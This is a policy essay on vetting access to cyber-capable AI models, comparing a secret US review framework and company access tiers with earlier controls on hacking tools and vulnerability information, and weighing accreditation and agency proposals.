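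The next day, officials went through the framework with the industry. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among the attendees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds Google and reports that the attendees agreed to the arrangement. However, a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would receive the details.

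What outsiders know therefore comes mostly from unnamed people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports these terms:

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release, and several parts of the administration take part in the review.
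- During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access.
- Open models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.

The limit on employees would fill a gap in the companies' own programmes, which restrict customers but not the staff who build the models. It would also leave officials with access to a new model while most of its developers have little or none.

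The exemption for open models has a practical basis, since nobody can recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. It spares smaller developers a month's delay, but Nolan found that some worried it would hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that the government had approved. The exemption also keeps the Chinese open models that most concern Washington out of the review, although a voluntary American review would have little effect on them anyway. The framework can therefore delay attackers' access to the very best models, but not to the open ones that follow some months later.

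Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests than for the rest of the rules. If the government published the exact threshold, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and foreign governments would learn which abilities the NSA worries about most. Publishing how a water company can apply to become a trusted partner would cause neither problem. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook only the companies have read can't protect the public.

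Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that by September groups from the left and the right were jointly asking the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted partner programme as one of "the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies couldn't find out how the programme worked.

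The order doesn't tell a regional bank that wants early access whether to apply to the government or to the AI company, what evidence to send or how long to wait. A large technology company could at least ask the officials it met in August. The bank would therefore be at a disadvantage even if the officials choosing partners were fair.

On September 30, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment with the White House. The commitment focuses on independent audits and companies' internal controls. Audits might eventually show whether a company's safeguards work, but the bank can't learn from them how to join the list. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen the June order,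 on the grounds that the public shouldn't have to take AI companies' assurances on faith.

Government review has also become part of a published programme, Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, where it still applied in early December.

### Access for other countries

The June directive treated America's closest allies the same as its adversaries. After Lutnick relaxed it, access depended more on employer than on nationality. An Indian engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again on June 26, but one at an unlisted bank in Mumbai could not. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Some had joined on June 2 and lost access to the newest model within weeks.

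American companies with staff abroad had to check their software as well as their lists of users. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee might unknowingly use a restricted model through a sales or coding tool that sends requests to it in the background. Checking for this is much easier for a bank with a compliance department than for a small security firm with two contractors abroad.

Two close allies have since had different experiences. Canada joined Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the White House asked for American review to come before the institute's tests. US agencies may need to act on a dangerous finding before anyone else hears of it. But the institute publishes some of the few independent tests of these models, so a delay affects people outside the British government as well as leaving British defenders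 less time to prepare. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the framework.

Critics of American control can argue that other countries would choose different defenders, even if American officials acted in good faith. Nearly all the hospitals in a country of six million people might keep their records in a program written by a local company with 40 employees. That country's government would put the company near the top of its list. American officials would have little reason to know of it, and an attack on it couldn't affect 100 million people. The June order directs American agencies to protect American systems, so putting foreign defenders first would be outside their job.

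Supporters of American control have two good replies. The most important software, such as Linux and the main web browsers, is the same everywhere, so American choices about access protect foreigners too. And a foreign government that receives a model for defence can also use it for spying, possibly against the US, which can't easily inspect what happens on another country's networks. The second reply is a strong reason for caution with foreign intelligence services, but a weaker one with the 40-person company, which could receive a scan of its code and suggested repairs without being able to give the model instructions.

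### A second gatekeeper

Government involvement disperses power in one respect, because no company can then decide entirely alone. Whether it also helps applicants depends on how the two decisions combine. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people apply, 100 of them are attackers, and the company and the government each admit 85% of honest applicants and 20% of attackers. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results are:

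| | Company alone | Both must approve | Either can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers admitted | 20 | 4 | 36 |
| Honest applicants admitted | 8,415 | 7,153 | 9,677 |

Requiring both approvals stops another 16 attackers but turns away another 1,262 honest applicants, about 79 for each extra attacker stopped. If an applicant needed only one approval, a defender whom the company had wrongly refused could still seek the government's approval, but more attackers would also get access.

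According to press accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic needed the government's approval in late June. There is no sign that officials could make either company serve someone it had refused, so the government's approval was required in addition to the company's own. The provision for rural hospitals and community banks could instead help defenders whom a company might overlook, but it instructs officials to make access easier, not to overrule a company's refusal.

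The benefit of a second check also depends on whether the government knows things the company doesn't. If officials ask for the same registration papers and certificates as the company, they will mostly make the same mistakes and add little except delay. But if intelligence agencies know that a respectable-looking security firm is working for a foreign government, they can stop an attacker no company could detect. This is the best argument for government vetting of the most dangerous uses, but a poor one for having officials approve ordinary business customers of a general-purpose model, as they reportedly did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

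A security firm that OpenAI refuses can apply to Anthropic, which uses different criteria. Another disadvantage of a shared list of early users is that a firm the government keeps off it loses this alternative until the models become more widely available or an open model becomes as capable. Officials can also abuse exclusive access, and the NSA, which has a leading role in the review, conducts its own hacking operations.

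### How the government compares with the companies

| | OpenAI and Anthropic | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Companies can generally choose their customers | The June order for a voluntary review; export law, on a disputed reading, for the directive |
| Published criteria | Requirements and lists of evidence, plus the company's judgement | None for trusted partners; the threshold for covered models is classified |
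| Challenging a refusal | No appeal at OpenAI as of August; a new application after seven days at Anthropic | No appeal in the June order, and no right to sue under it |
| Accountability | Customers, investors and the law | Elections, Congress and the courts |

The companies do better than the government at publishing their criteria, though both companies keep wide discretion. Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own process for admitting users doesn't meet that standard either, since it doesn't promise to tell applicants why they were refused.

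In principle, the government is more accountable than an AI company, because voters can remove an administration but not the head of a company. But voters can hold officials accountable only if they can see what those officials decided. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, told O'Brien that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." If officials had wrongly left a hospital supplier off the list for GPT-5.6 Sol, the supplier's representative in Congress would have had no published rule to cite and no written decision to question.

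The compulsory directive was in some ways easier to challenge than the voluntary arrangements, because the Commerce Department had to put it in writing and cite a law. Within two weeks, the press had published the letter, legal scholars had disputed its reasoning, members of Congress had demanded the evidence and a company had sued. OpenAI's customer list gave outsiders much less to challenge, because OpenAI had formally agreed to it and nobody had published the names.

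## Earlier vetting of hacking tools and vulnerability information

Companies and governments decided who could have hacking tools, or early information about software flaws, long before AI models could write exploits. Four of these schemes have run long enough to show who got access, who didn't, and whether the tools and information stayed restricted.

| Scheme | What it restricts | Who decides | Main check |
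|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) | Details of flaws before the patch is out | Microsoft | Whether the applicant sells products that protect Microsoft's customers |
| Cobalt Strike | Software that imitates an attacker inside a network | Its maker, within US export law | The buyer's identity, location and reason for wanting it |
| IDA Pro | Software for studying compiled programs | Its maker | The buyer's identity |
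| Wassenaar Arrangement | Exports of tools for making and running "intrusion software" | Member governments | The item, the destination and the user |

### Microsoft's early warnings to security vendors

Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday each month. An attacker can compare the new code with the old, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Van Horenbeeck (2012) explains in *Inside the MAPP program* that Microsoft started the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 because security vendors had to study each patch in the same way before they could write a signature, a pattern that lets their products recognise an attack. Members get a technical description of the flaw shortly before the patch is released. Sometimes they also get a proof of concept, a harmless file that triggers the flaw, to test their signatures.

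Membership is free, but Microsoft currently requires members to sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products or services that block attacks on its customers, write their own signatures, and declare any duty to report flaws to a third party. Companies that sell penetration testing tools can't join, and independent researchers and universities usually have no qualifying product. Emergency response teams can join a side programme, which supplies lists of malicious web addresses but no early warnings.

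These exclusions do less harm than they would in an AI programme. Someone with no customers to protect has little use for a day's notice of a Microsoft flaw, and gets the patch on Tuesday with everyone else. But an independent researcher left out of Daybreak Red lacks a tool that would help with everyday work. Microsoft otherwise left itself much the same freedom as the AI companies. Its *MAPP Criteria* describes the entry conditions as "objective, measurable, and tailored" but reserves decisions to the company's "sole discretion".

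The best-documented leak came in March 2012. Two days after patching a serious flaw in remote desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer over a network, Microsoft learned of public code that used the flaw to crash machines. According to Microsoft's *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012), the code appeared to match what the company had given MAPP members. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised data in the code that he had written himself. He had sent that data to a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, so it could have leaked at several points. In May, Wee's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had expelled it.

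Expelling DPTech stopped it from leaking anything else but couldn't undo the leak of the code. The damage was limited because the patch was already out, and Microsoft knew of no public code that could take over a machine, only code that could crash one.

The 2025 case was more serious and is still unresolved. That May, a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7. ProPublica reports that attacks had begun by July 7, a day before the patch. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) lists hospitals and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons among the targets. It also reports that at least three Chinese groups took part,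 and that security experts saw the timing and the simultaneous attacks as signs of a leak.

This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial, because someone could have learned of the flaw through the contest or found it independently. Beijing denied involvement, and Microsoft wouldn't disclose the status of its investigation.

There was, however, good reason to worry about some members even if they had leaked nothing. The Wire China counted at least 19 Chinese companies among roughly 100 partners. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and the consultant Dakota Cary found that China's foreign intelligence service could see those reports. Twelve of the 19 also had agreements to support a vulnerability database that the service runs. A Chinese member might therefore have to choose between its promise to Microsoft and its duty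 to its government. Microsoft could not have found this conflict by vetting an applicant in 2008, because the rules didn't exist yet.

In July 2025 Microsoft cut back what it shares with members in countries that make companies report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members now get general information six hours before the patch, with no proof of concept. Other new members get 24 hours' notice, and experienced ones that share data about attacks can get five days. Microsoft still listed Alibaba, Baidu and several other Chinese companies as partners in June 2026.

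Keeping the Chinese members has a security benefit, since many people in China rely on Chinese products to protect Microsoft software. It also benefits Microsoft commercially. The Wire China argues that the company would find it hard to do business in China while excluding Chinese partners, although the country provides less than 2% of its revenue. If money influenced this decision, it led Microsoft to keep risky members rather than exclude rivals.

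Microsoft's new rule is based on the laws a company is subject to and doesn't require proof of misconduct. This is unfair to an honest Chinese vendor, which can do nothing to qualify for more information. But Microsoft can apply the rule without finding out who leaked information, and the vendor knows why it receives less. Anthropic considers a similar risk, that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, but no longer says so on its help page.

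Six hours of early access may still be too long. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* warned that attackers could turn a flaw into a working exploit within hours, and reported that 38% of critical exposures from the monthly patches stay open for more than five days. An attacker who gets the information early can have an exploit ready before most customers can install the patch.

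The risk of a leak depends on the number of members as well as how trustworthy each one is. If each of 100 companies had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. With 20 such companies, it would be 18%. If better vetting cut each company's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a leak among all 100 would fall to about 10%. Sharing a secret this widely therefore requires nearly perfect vetting, which is a respectable argument for the short lists that critics of Project Glasswing dislike.

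### Cobalt Strike and its unlicensed copies

A company that hires people to attack its network usually wants to know what would happen after a break-in. Cobalt Strike lets these testers act like an intruder who is already inside, so the company can see whether its staff notice. Its owner, Fortra, says the product "aspires to differ little" from the malware it imitates.

Fortra decides who may buy Cobalt Strike, within limits set by US export law. The company checks every order and trial request for signs of deception, screens foreign ones against US government lists of prohibited parties, and considers whether the buyer's location and stated use are plausible. It reports all foreign sales and trials to the government. Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing* lists a starting price of $3,540 per user per year as part of a bundle.

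An account on the Cobalt Strike website describes a trial request from a detective in a small town's police department. The sellers had no concerns about the department's identity or location, but they refused because they couldn't see why it would need such a tool. Checking documents alone would have let the request through. Judging a buyer's need could exclude an honest buyer with an unusual reason, and the sellers admit that screening reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

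The British company MDSec is stricter with a similar tool. In *Nighthawk*, MDSec explains that it sells at least three licences at a time and so turns away individuals, contractors and one-person testing teams. People criticised this on social media. In an unusually candid reply, MDSec said that the price and the minimum order made vetting much easier because they left mostly established teams, the customers it most wanted. The minimum order saves MDSec work and suits its business, but it isn't evidence that a consultant working alone is more likely to misuse the tool.

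Criminals mostly avoided Fortra's checks by using stolen older copies with the licence protection removed. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware spread with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries, which delayed test results and chemotherapy. Hackers working in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used stolen copies. The UK's National Crime Agency says that legal versions come with training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use the stolen ones.

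On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share threat information, to disrupt the servers that criminals were using. The three could then notify internet providers, which took servers offline, and they made copyright claims against the altered software. In June 2024, the National Crime Agency led police from several countries in a week of action against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 were offline. The operation followed two and a half years of work.

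Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% over two years. The average time between finding a copy and taking it down fell to less than a week in the US and less than two weeks worldwide. Part of the 80% drop could be due to criminals hiding their copies better or moving to other tools, and Fortra has a reason to make its efforts look good. But the action covered so many servers, 593 in one week, that it probably did make the tool harder to abuse.

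Screening buyers was still useful after the leak because the criminals' copies were mostly old and Fortra could better protect new ones. It now weakens the trial version and puts a customer identifier in the files the full version generates, which can link a leaked file to a customer. But after the leak, criminals who couldn't buy Cobalt Strike could use stolen copies, so the restriction mainly affected honest testers whom Fortra refused and who obeyed the law.

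### IDA Pro and the free alternative

Most software reaches its users as machine code, which people can barely read. IDA Pro, made by the Belgian company Hex-Rays, translates machine code into a form analysts can follow, and an add-on called a decompiler approximately reconstructs the original source code. Analysts use such tools to find out what malware does, and attackers can use them to look for flaws in programs whose source code is secret.

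Hex-Rays says on its *Create an account* page that it routinely checks would-be buyers and "may refuse to sell in some cases" because of the nature of its products, but it doesn't list its grounds for refusing. Refused buyers seem to have left little public record, so it's hard to say how often Hex-Rays turned away honest people.

The price probably excluded more of them. In April 2024, Hex-Rays listed IDA Pro at $1,975 and a decompiler for one common type of processor at $2,765, or $4,740 together. A bank's security team can easily pay that, but the price would rule out the tool for a student even if Hex-Rays approved the purchase. Pirated copies of IDA circulated for years, so, as with Cobalt Strike, people willing to break the law could get the tool without payment or approval.

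In March 2019 the US National Security Agency released Ghidra, a tool it had built for its own analysts, and soon afterwards published the source code. Ghidra is free, includes a decompiler and does much of the same work as IDA Pro. Anyone can download it without an application or an identity check. A lecturer could now give it to an entire class, and a student could practise with it for years before having any record to show an employer. Buying IDA Pro with one decompiler for each of 30 students would have cost $142,200 at 2024 list prices, before any discount.

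Nobody seems to have measured how many people entered the field this way, so the case for Ghidra's effect rests on what it made possible. Its release probably harmed security little. Attackers could download Ghidra too, but those who wanted a good tool for reading machine code could already get a stolen one, so the release most helped people who had been obeying the rules.

Hex-Rays has also introduced cheaper versions of IDA. Its 2024 price list includes IDA Home, sold only to individuals, at $365, and it has since offered a version of IDA Pro from €1,099 a year. Competition from Ghidra, which is free, is an obvious reason to sell cheaper versions, although the prices alone don't prove it was the cause. In May 2026, buyers still had to pass an identity check before they could activate a licence, according to Hex-Rays' documentation. The check matters much less now, because anyone who fails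 or declines it can use Ghidra.

People outside the AI companies' programmes can similarly avoid vetting by using open-weight models, though these are a less complete substitute because they lag behind the restricted models.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 41 countries, and India since 2017, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each country restricts their export under its own laws. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists after proposals by France and the UK. Covington's *Wassenaar cyber-surveillance controls and US exceptionalism* (2018) traces the change to concerns that repressive governments were using such software to spy on dissidents and reporters.

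The definition covers software designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections and then, for example, extract data. The members restricted the products that generate, deliver or control this software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. A company would therefore need a licence to sell a spyware control system to a foreign police force, but a traveller could carry an infected phone across a border without breaking the law.

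An exploit also defeats a device's protections, and a good vulnerability report often explains how to exploit the flaw, so the report could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Just Security warned early on that countries would struggle to write rules that covered FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, without also covering vulnerability information or self-updating programs.

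In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule on exporting hacking tools. Rapid7's *Wassenaar Arrangement Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) examined the rule's effect on Metasploit, the company's penetration testing tool. It noted that under US law, showing source code to a foreign national or exchanging information could count as an export. An American researcher explaining an unpublished exploit to a foreign colleague at the next desk might therefore have needed a licence. The dispute over whether answering a foreigner's prompt to Fable 5 was an export depends on the same idea.

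Security companies objected that the definition was vague. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015) reports fears that the rule would stifle the international exchanges that defenders rely on. *BIS public comment* (2015), a response to the draft, points out that the rule would have exempted published research but controlled private messages, and researchers often share their results only with a client or the software's maker. A researcher might have needed permission to report a flaw privately to a company in Germany, but not to publish it where attackers could read it.

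The department withdrew the draft in response to what Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* calls a "deluge" of opposing comments. Criticism continued, including from a House committee, and the department then worked with other agencies to revise the US approach. In March 2016 it said the US would try to get the intrusion software controls removed altogether. Removing them would have pleased many researchers but also freed the trade in surveillance tools that had prompted the controls.

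In December 2017 the members agreed on narrower wording. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure who had helped rewrite the text, told CyberScoop that people reporting vulnerabilities or responding to break-ins would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad. Virus Bulletin, which had feared that the old wording would seriously hinder both kinds of work, welcomed the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017).

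The exemptions depend on what someone is doing, so a student and a large bank can report a flaw on the same terms, and neither has to prove a track record. A similar AI policy would let anyone use a capable model to confirm and report a flaw, and would require vetting only for other uses. It would be harder to apply, because a request for an exploit looks the same whether the user then reports the flaw or attacks with it. Under an export law, a false statement can be punished afterwards, but that would not undo the harm to the victim of an attack.

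The controls that remained also had side effects. MDSec needed licences for Nighthawk and obtained general ones covering the EU, the US and a few other countries, such as Japan and Australia. It chose not to apply for individual licences to sell elsewhere, and said it had rejected more enquiries for this reason than it had accepted. An honest testing firm in Brazil or India therefore couldn't buy the tool, though no government had decided the firm was dangerous.

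Export controls also couldn't contain the trade completely. China isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, software is easy to copy, and MDSec warned that buyers could set up shell companies in approved countries. Spyware vendors were still active in 2026, when Anthropic named them among those trying to misuse Claude. The controls may have made some sales harder, but nobody has a good count of how many they prevented.

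Governments took four years to correct the wording. The draft rule's fate shows that outsiders can change a bad decision when officials publish it and invite comments. The White House has not done this with its framework for AI models. But four years is several times as long as the lead that restricted AI models have had over open ones.

### How a hosted model differs

Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic never receive a copy of the restricted models, so the companies can usually see what a customer is doing and close the account in minutes. Fortra could not do this with stolen copies of Cobalt Strike, and the police needed years of preparation to take several hundred of them offline.

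Before the AI companies' programmes began, MDSec was already letting customers try its hacking tool Nighthawk without giving them a copy to keep. It refused to send out trial copies because trial copies of other tools had leaked. Prospective customers who insisted on trying Nighthawk had to do so in an isolated lab that MDSec ran.

Monitoring might also have helped Microsoft in 2025. It couldn't see who read or forwarded the description of the SharePoint flaws it had sent its members. If someone had used a hosted model to write the exploit, the company running the model could have searched its stored prompts for a request about the same flaw. This would have worked only if the company had kept the prompts and the attacker had used that company's model.

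The model's output can be copied as easily as any other document, so a list of unpatched flaws can leak, as MAPP's information did in 2012. The risk of sharing a secret with many organisations therefore still applies to the findings of Glasswing's members, if not to the model. If someone stole the model's weights, the company could no longer monitor or withdraw the model either, and the thief could run it much as criminals ran unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike.

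Ghidra is a poor precedent for giving everyone the strongest models. It helps an analyst read a program, but the analyst still has to understand the code and find the flaw. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit overnight for engineers with no security training. A free tool that mostly helps skilled people adds less danger than one that can replace their skill.

Hosting also gives the gatekeeper more power over honest users than the older sellers had. Someone who bought IDA Pro in 2018 can still run that copy offline, even if Hex-Rays now objects, and can examine a client's secret program without showing it to anybody. Mythos 5 users usually have to let Anthropic store their prompts, and they all lost access to the model on the evening of June 12, 2026.

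## Proposals for a different gatekeeper

In their May 2025 report on differential access, Ee and Kraprayoon tell AI developers how to choose which defenders get a powerful model, and mostly leave the choice to the developers. Later proposals keep tiers of access, but many would have someone other than the developer make the decision or at least check it.

### The 2025 plan and what the companies built

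A developer following the 2025 report first measures the model's cyber skills on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (the skills of a well-funded state). The highest score in any area counts. The developer then chooses one of three approaches, or a mixture:

- *Promote access* suits lower-risk models. The developer opens the model widely and encourages defenders to use it, for instance with discounts or early access.
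- *Manage access* suits medium-risk models. The developer sets up tiers, checks identities and monitors use.
- *Deny by default* suits models that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders get in, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments.

The report also sorts defenders by how much damage a successful attack on them would do, and by how well they could use and protect a powerful tool. "Keystone defenders", such as Apple and CrowdStrike, score high on both. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many energy companies, are just as important but lack the staff and modern systems to use AI well. "Force multipliers", such as independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and universities, have the skills but don't run critical systems. The report puts them behind the other two groups.

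It then works through four schemes, and the companies have since built something close to each of them.

| Scheme in the 2025 report | Closest equivalent in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Early access and support for firms that make security tools for critical infrastructure | OpenAI's partner programme and subsidised access | The report also wanted governments to provide test facilities |
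| Authorisation for security researchers | Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access | The report would have let individuals develop exploits |
| A small coalition of keystone defenders | Project Glasswing | Very little |
| Simulated attacks as a service, so that clients never use the model themselves | Anthropic's free scans of open-source projects | The scans look for flaws in code and don't imitate a state's attack on a whole network |

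The scheme for researchers matters most to people outside large organisations. Filters would stop ordinary users from requesting exploits, but authorised researchers could turn on that ability after an identity check. They would have to log in securely for each use and accept closer monitoring. The report suggests finding these researchers through channels such as bug bounty programmes, and says there could be tens of thousands of them. It argues that a broad restriction would penalise the people who do much of the work of securing open-source software.

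OpenAI's programme looked much like this in May 2026, when a vetted user could get a working exploit for a published flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) contrasts that programme with access for "a small closed circle", and adds that a wider programme lets more organisations try to reproduce each other's results. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have put exploit development in tiers that individuals can't apply for.

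The 2025 report predicted this, warning that force multipliers would probably be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities rose sharply, because they are numerous and hard to oversee. As an alternative to shutting them out, it proposed letting those with strong track records use the model inside a closely monitored virtual lab. But the lab would be at least as useful for people who don't have a strong track record yet, since the supervision partly makes up for what the developer doesn't know about them.

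### From managing access to promoting it

By June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon thought the companies had focused too much on managing access. They wanted a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines quickly.

The programme would start by deciding whom to help first. Ee and Kraprayoon would begin with energy, water, transport and communications, and consider how long each service takes to recover. A well-protected power grid may be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. They would also prioritise software and devices that many sectors share. The four most commonly exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, which are often security products.

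Next, somebody has to turn a model into a tool that a water company can safely use. National laboratories could provide digital copies of industrial control systems for testing, so that a failed test wouldn't cut off anyone's water. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching security flaws in hospital systems, and one of its teams is building digital copies of those systems. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to develop them.

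Finally, engineers would work inside the organisations that need help, as engineers from the software company Palantir do with its military customers. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that banks and pension funds could help pay, since they would lose money if the software they depend on failed.

This plan is better for hospitals and utilities than handing out credits, because it provides people as well as tokens. It does less for independent researchers, who don't run such institutions and still need an AI company to give them access.

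### One accreditation for every company

The 2025 report briefly suggests that an independent body could accredit individuals as qualified cyber experts. Such a body might know more about security work than an AI company, and it would have no conflict of interest when an applicant competes with that company. *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* (2026), from the software industry group BSA, calls for one voluntary process with clear criteria, run jointly by government and industry. It addresses who gets new models first and doesn't propose a credential for individuals. Neither source proposes a credential that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all accept, but their ideas could be combined into one.

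The body would check an applicant's identity, test their skills and investigate complaints. The first application might take weeks, but joining a second company's programme would take minutes. If one company caught a member attacking a hospital, the body could cancel that member's credential at every company. The AI companies should pay most of the cost, because high applicant fees would exclude the same people that expensive certificates exclude today.

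Liability is a harder problem. The attacker would be primarily responsible, but victims would also seek compensation from someone able to pay, so the body would need insurance. It would get the blame for every attacker it admitted but very little for refusing honest people, so it would tend to be too strict. The 2025 report suggests that governments could give legal protection to independent researchers and to developers that have proper safeguards. Governments could extend this protection to an accreditation body that followed its own rules, while leaving it liable for carelessness.

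A draft British law would make a professional credential a condition of legal protection for security work. Computer Weekly reports that the UK government promised in December 2025 to reform the Computer Misuse Act of 1990, which campaigners say holds back such work. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, the draft defence would protect only UK nationals with an active charter from the UK Cyber Security Council, about 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals. It would cover only scanning and would exclude bug bounty hunters and independent researchers.

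The CyberUp Campaign's *Protecting legitimate cyber security activity* argues for a legal defence based on principles, with courts hearing evidence from expert bodies if needed. That would be fairer to someone without chartered status. But a court judges what a person has already done, while an AI company has to decide whether to grant access beforehand, so the company can't entirely replace accreditation with this approach.

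The main objection to shared accreditation is that one mistaken decision about an applicant would apply at every company. Suppose three companies each wrongly refuse 30% of honest applicants and admit 20% of attackers, their mistakes are independent, and everyone applies to all three. The table compares this with a single body that makes mistakes at the same rates.

| | Three separate checks | One shared check |
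|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants who get at least one model | 97.3% | 70% |
| Attackers who get at least one model | 48.8% | 20% |

The shared check is much better at keeping attackers out than separate checks by each company, because an attacker needs access to only one model. But it leaves 30% of honest applicants without access to any model, compared with under 3% with separate checks. In practice the gap would be smaller, because the companies would make some of the same mistakes.

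The body's refusals could also become a blacklist. A refusal might result from a misread passport, yet companies could treat it as evidence that the applicant was dangerous. To prevent this, the body could tell companies only who holds a valid credential, so that they could not distinguish a refused applicant from someone who had never applied. Companies could also still be allowed to admit people without the credential, though this would reduce the security benefit somewhat.

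A blacklist could arise even without an accreditation body. AI companies already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. *Frontier Model Forum's Progress Update* describes shared guidance and test data on dual-use prompts. If companies also shared the names of suspicious users, those users could lose access everywhere without an exam or a hearing.

The body would also create security risks. It would hold the identity documents of thousands of people who know how to break into computers, which a foreign intelligence service would want. Someone who forged or stole a credential could get into several companies' models. Established testing firms might also slowly capture the body by supplying the experts who write its exams. These firms would benefit from exams that new competitors found hard to pass or afford.

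A credential could in principle work across borders, unlike the proposed British defence. But the accrediting body would have to verify documents from many countries, and a government could still forbid a company from serving some accredited people.

### A public agency

The US government already acts as a gatekeeper through the White House's unpublished list of trusted partners. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes a more formal system in which CAISI or independent verification organisations must review leading models. The review would cover models, not users. The proposal could be extended by having an agency also decide, under a published law, which users get access.

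Such a law is possible even where national security is involved. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models under published articles of the AI Act. The US review, by contrast, depends on a classified threshold. Both concern a government's own access to models, but a law on admitting users could likewise state who qualifies, how long a decision may take and how to challenge it.

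The agency would probably be slow. If it had 20 reviewers and each handled five applications a day, 10,000 applications would take 100 working days, or about 20 weeks. The last applicants could spend most of their head start over open-weight models waiting for approval. Taxpayers would have to pay for more reviewers, and Third Way says observers across the political spectrum already consider CAISI understaffed. An agency would therefore make more sense for a few hundred applicants to the most dangerous tier than for everyone who wants to analyse malware.

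The law could at least require a public agency to consider people without credentials and give them reasons for its decisions. How generously the agency treated them would depend on the law and the officials. If it gave an attacker access, the victim would probably struggle to sue it, because American law largely protects government agencies from claims over decisions that involve judgement. The AI company would point to the agency's approval. Unless the law kept the company responsible for monitoring, neither the company nor the agency would have a strong financial reason to be careful.

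Government control can also fail by cutting off every user at once, as the 18-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a middle option. An agency that vetted users could provide part of it, since it could suspend one suspicious customer without taking the model away from everyone else.

Separate national agencies would duplicate each other's work. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns that competing national standards for testing models could leave companies with a confusing patchwork. Separate vetting of users in each country would be worse for a small testing firm, which might need five approvals to serve clients in five countries. Agencies could recognise each other's decisions, but each would then depend on the least careful agency.

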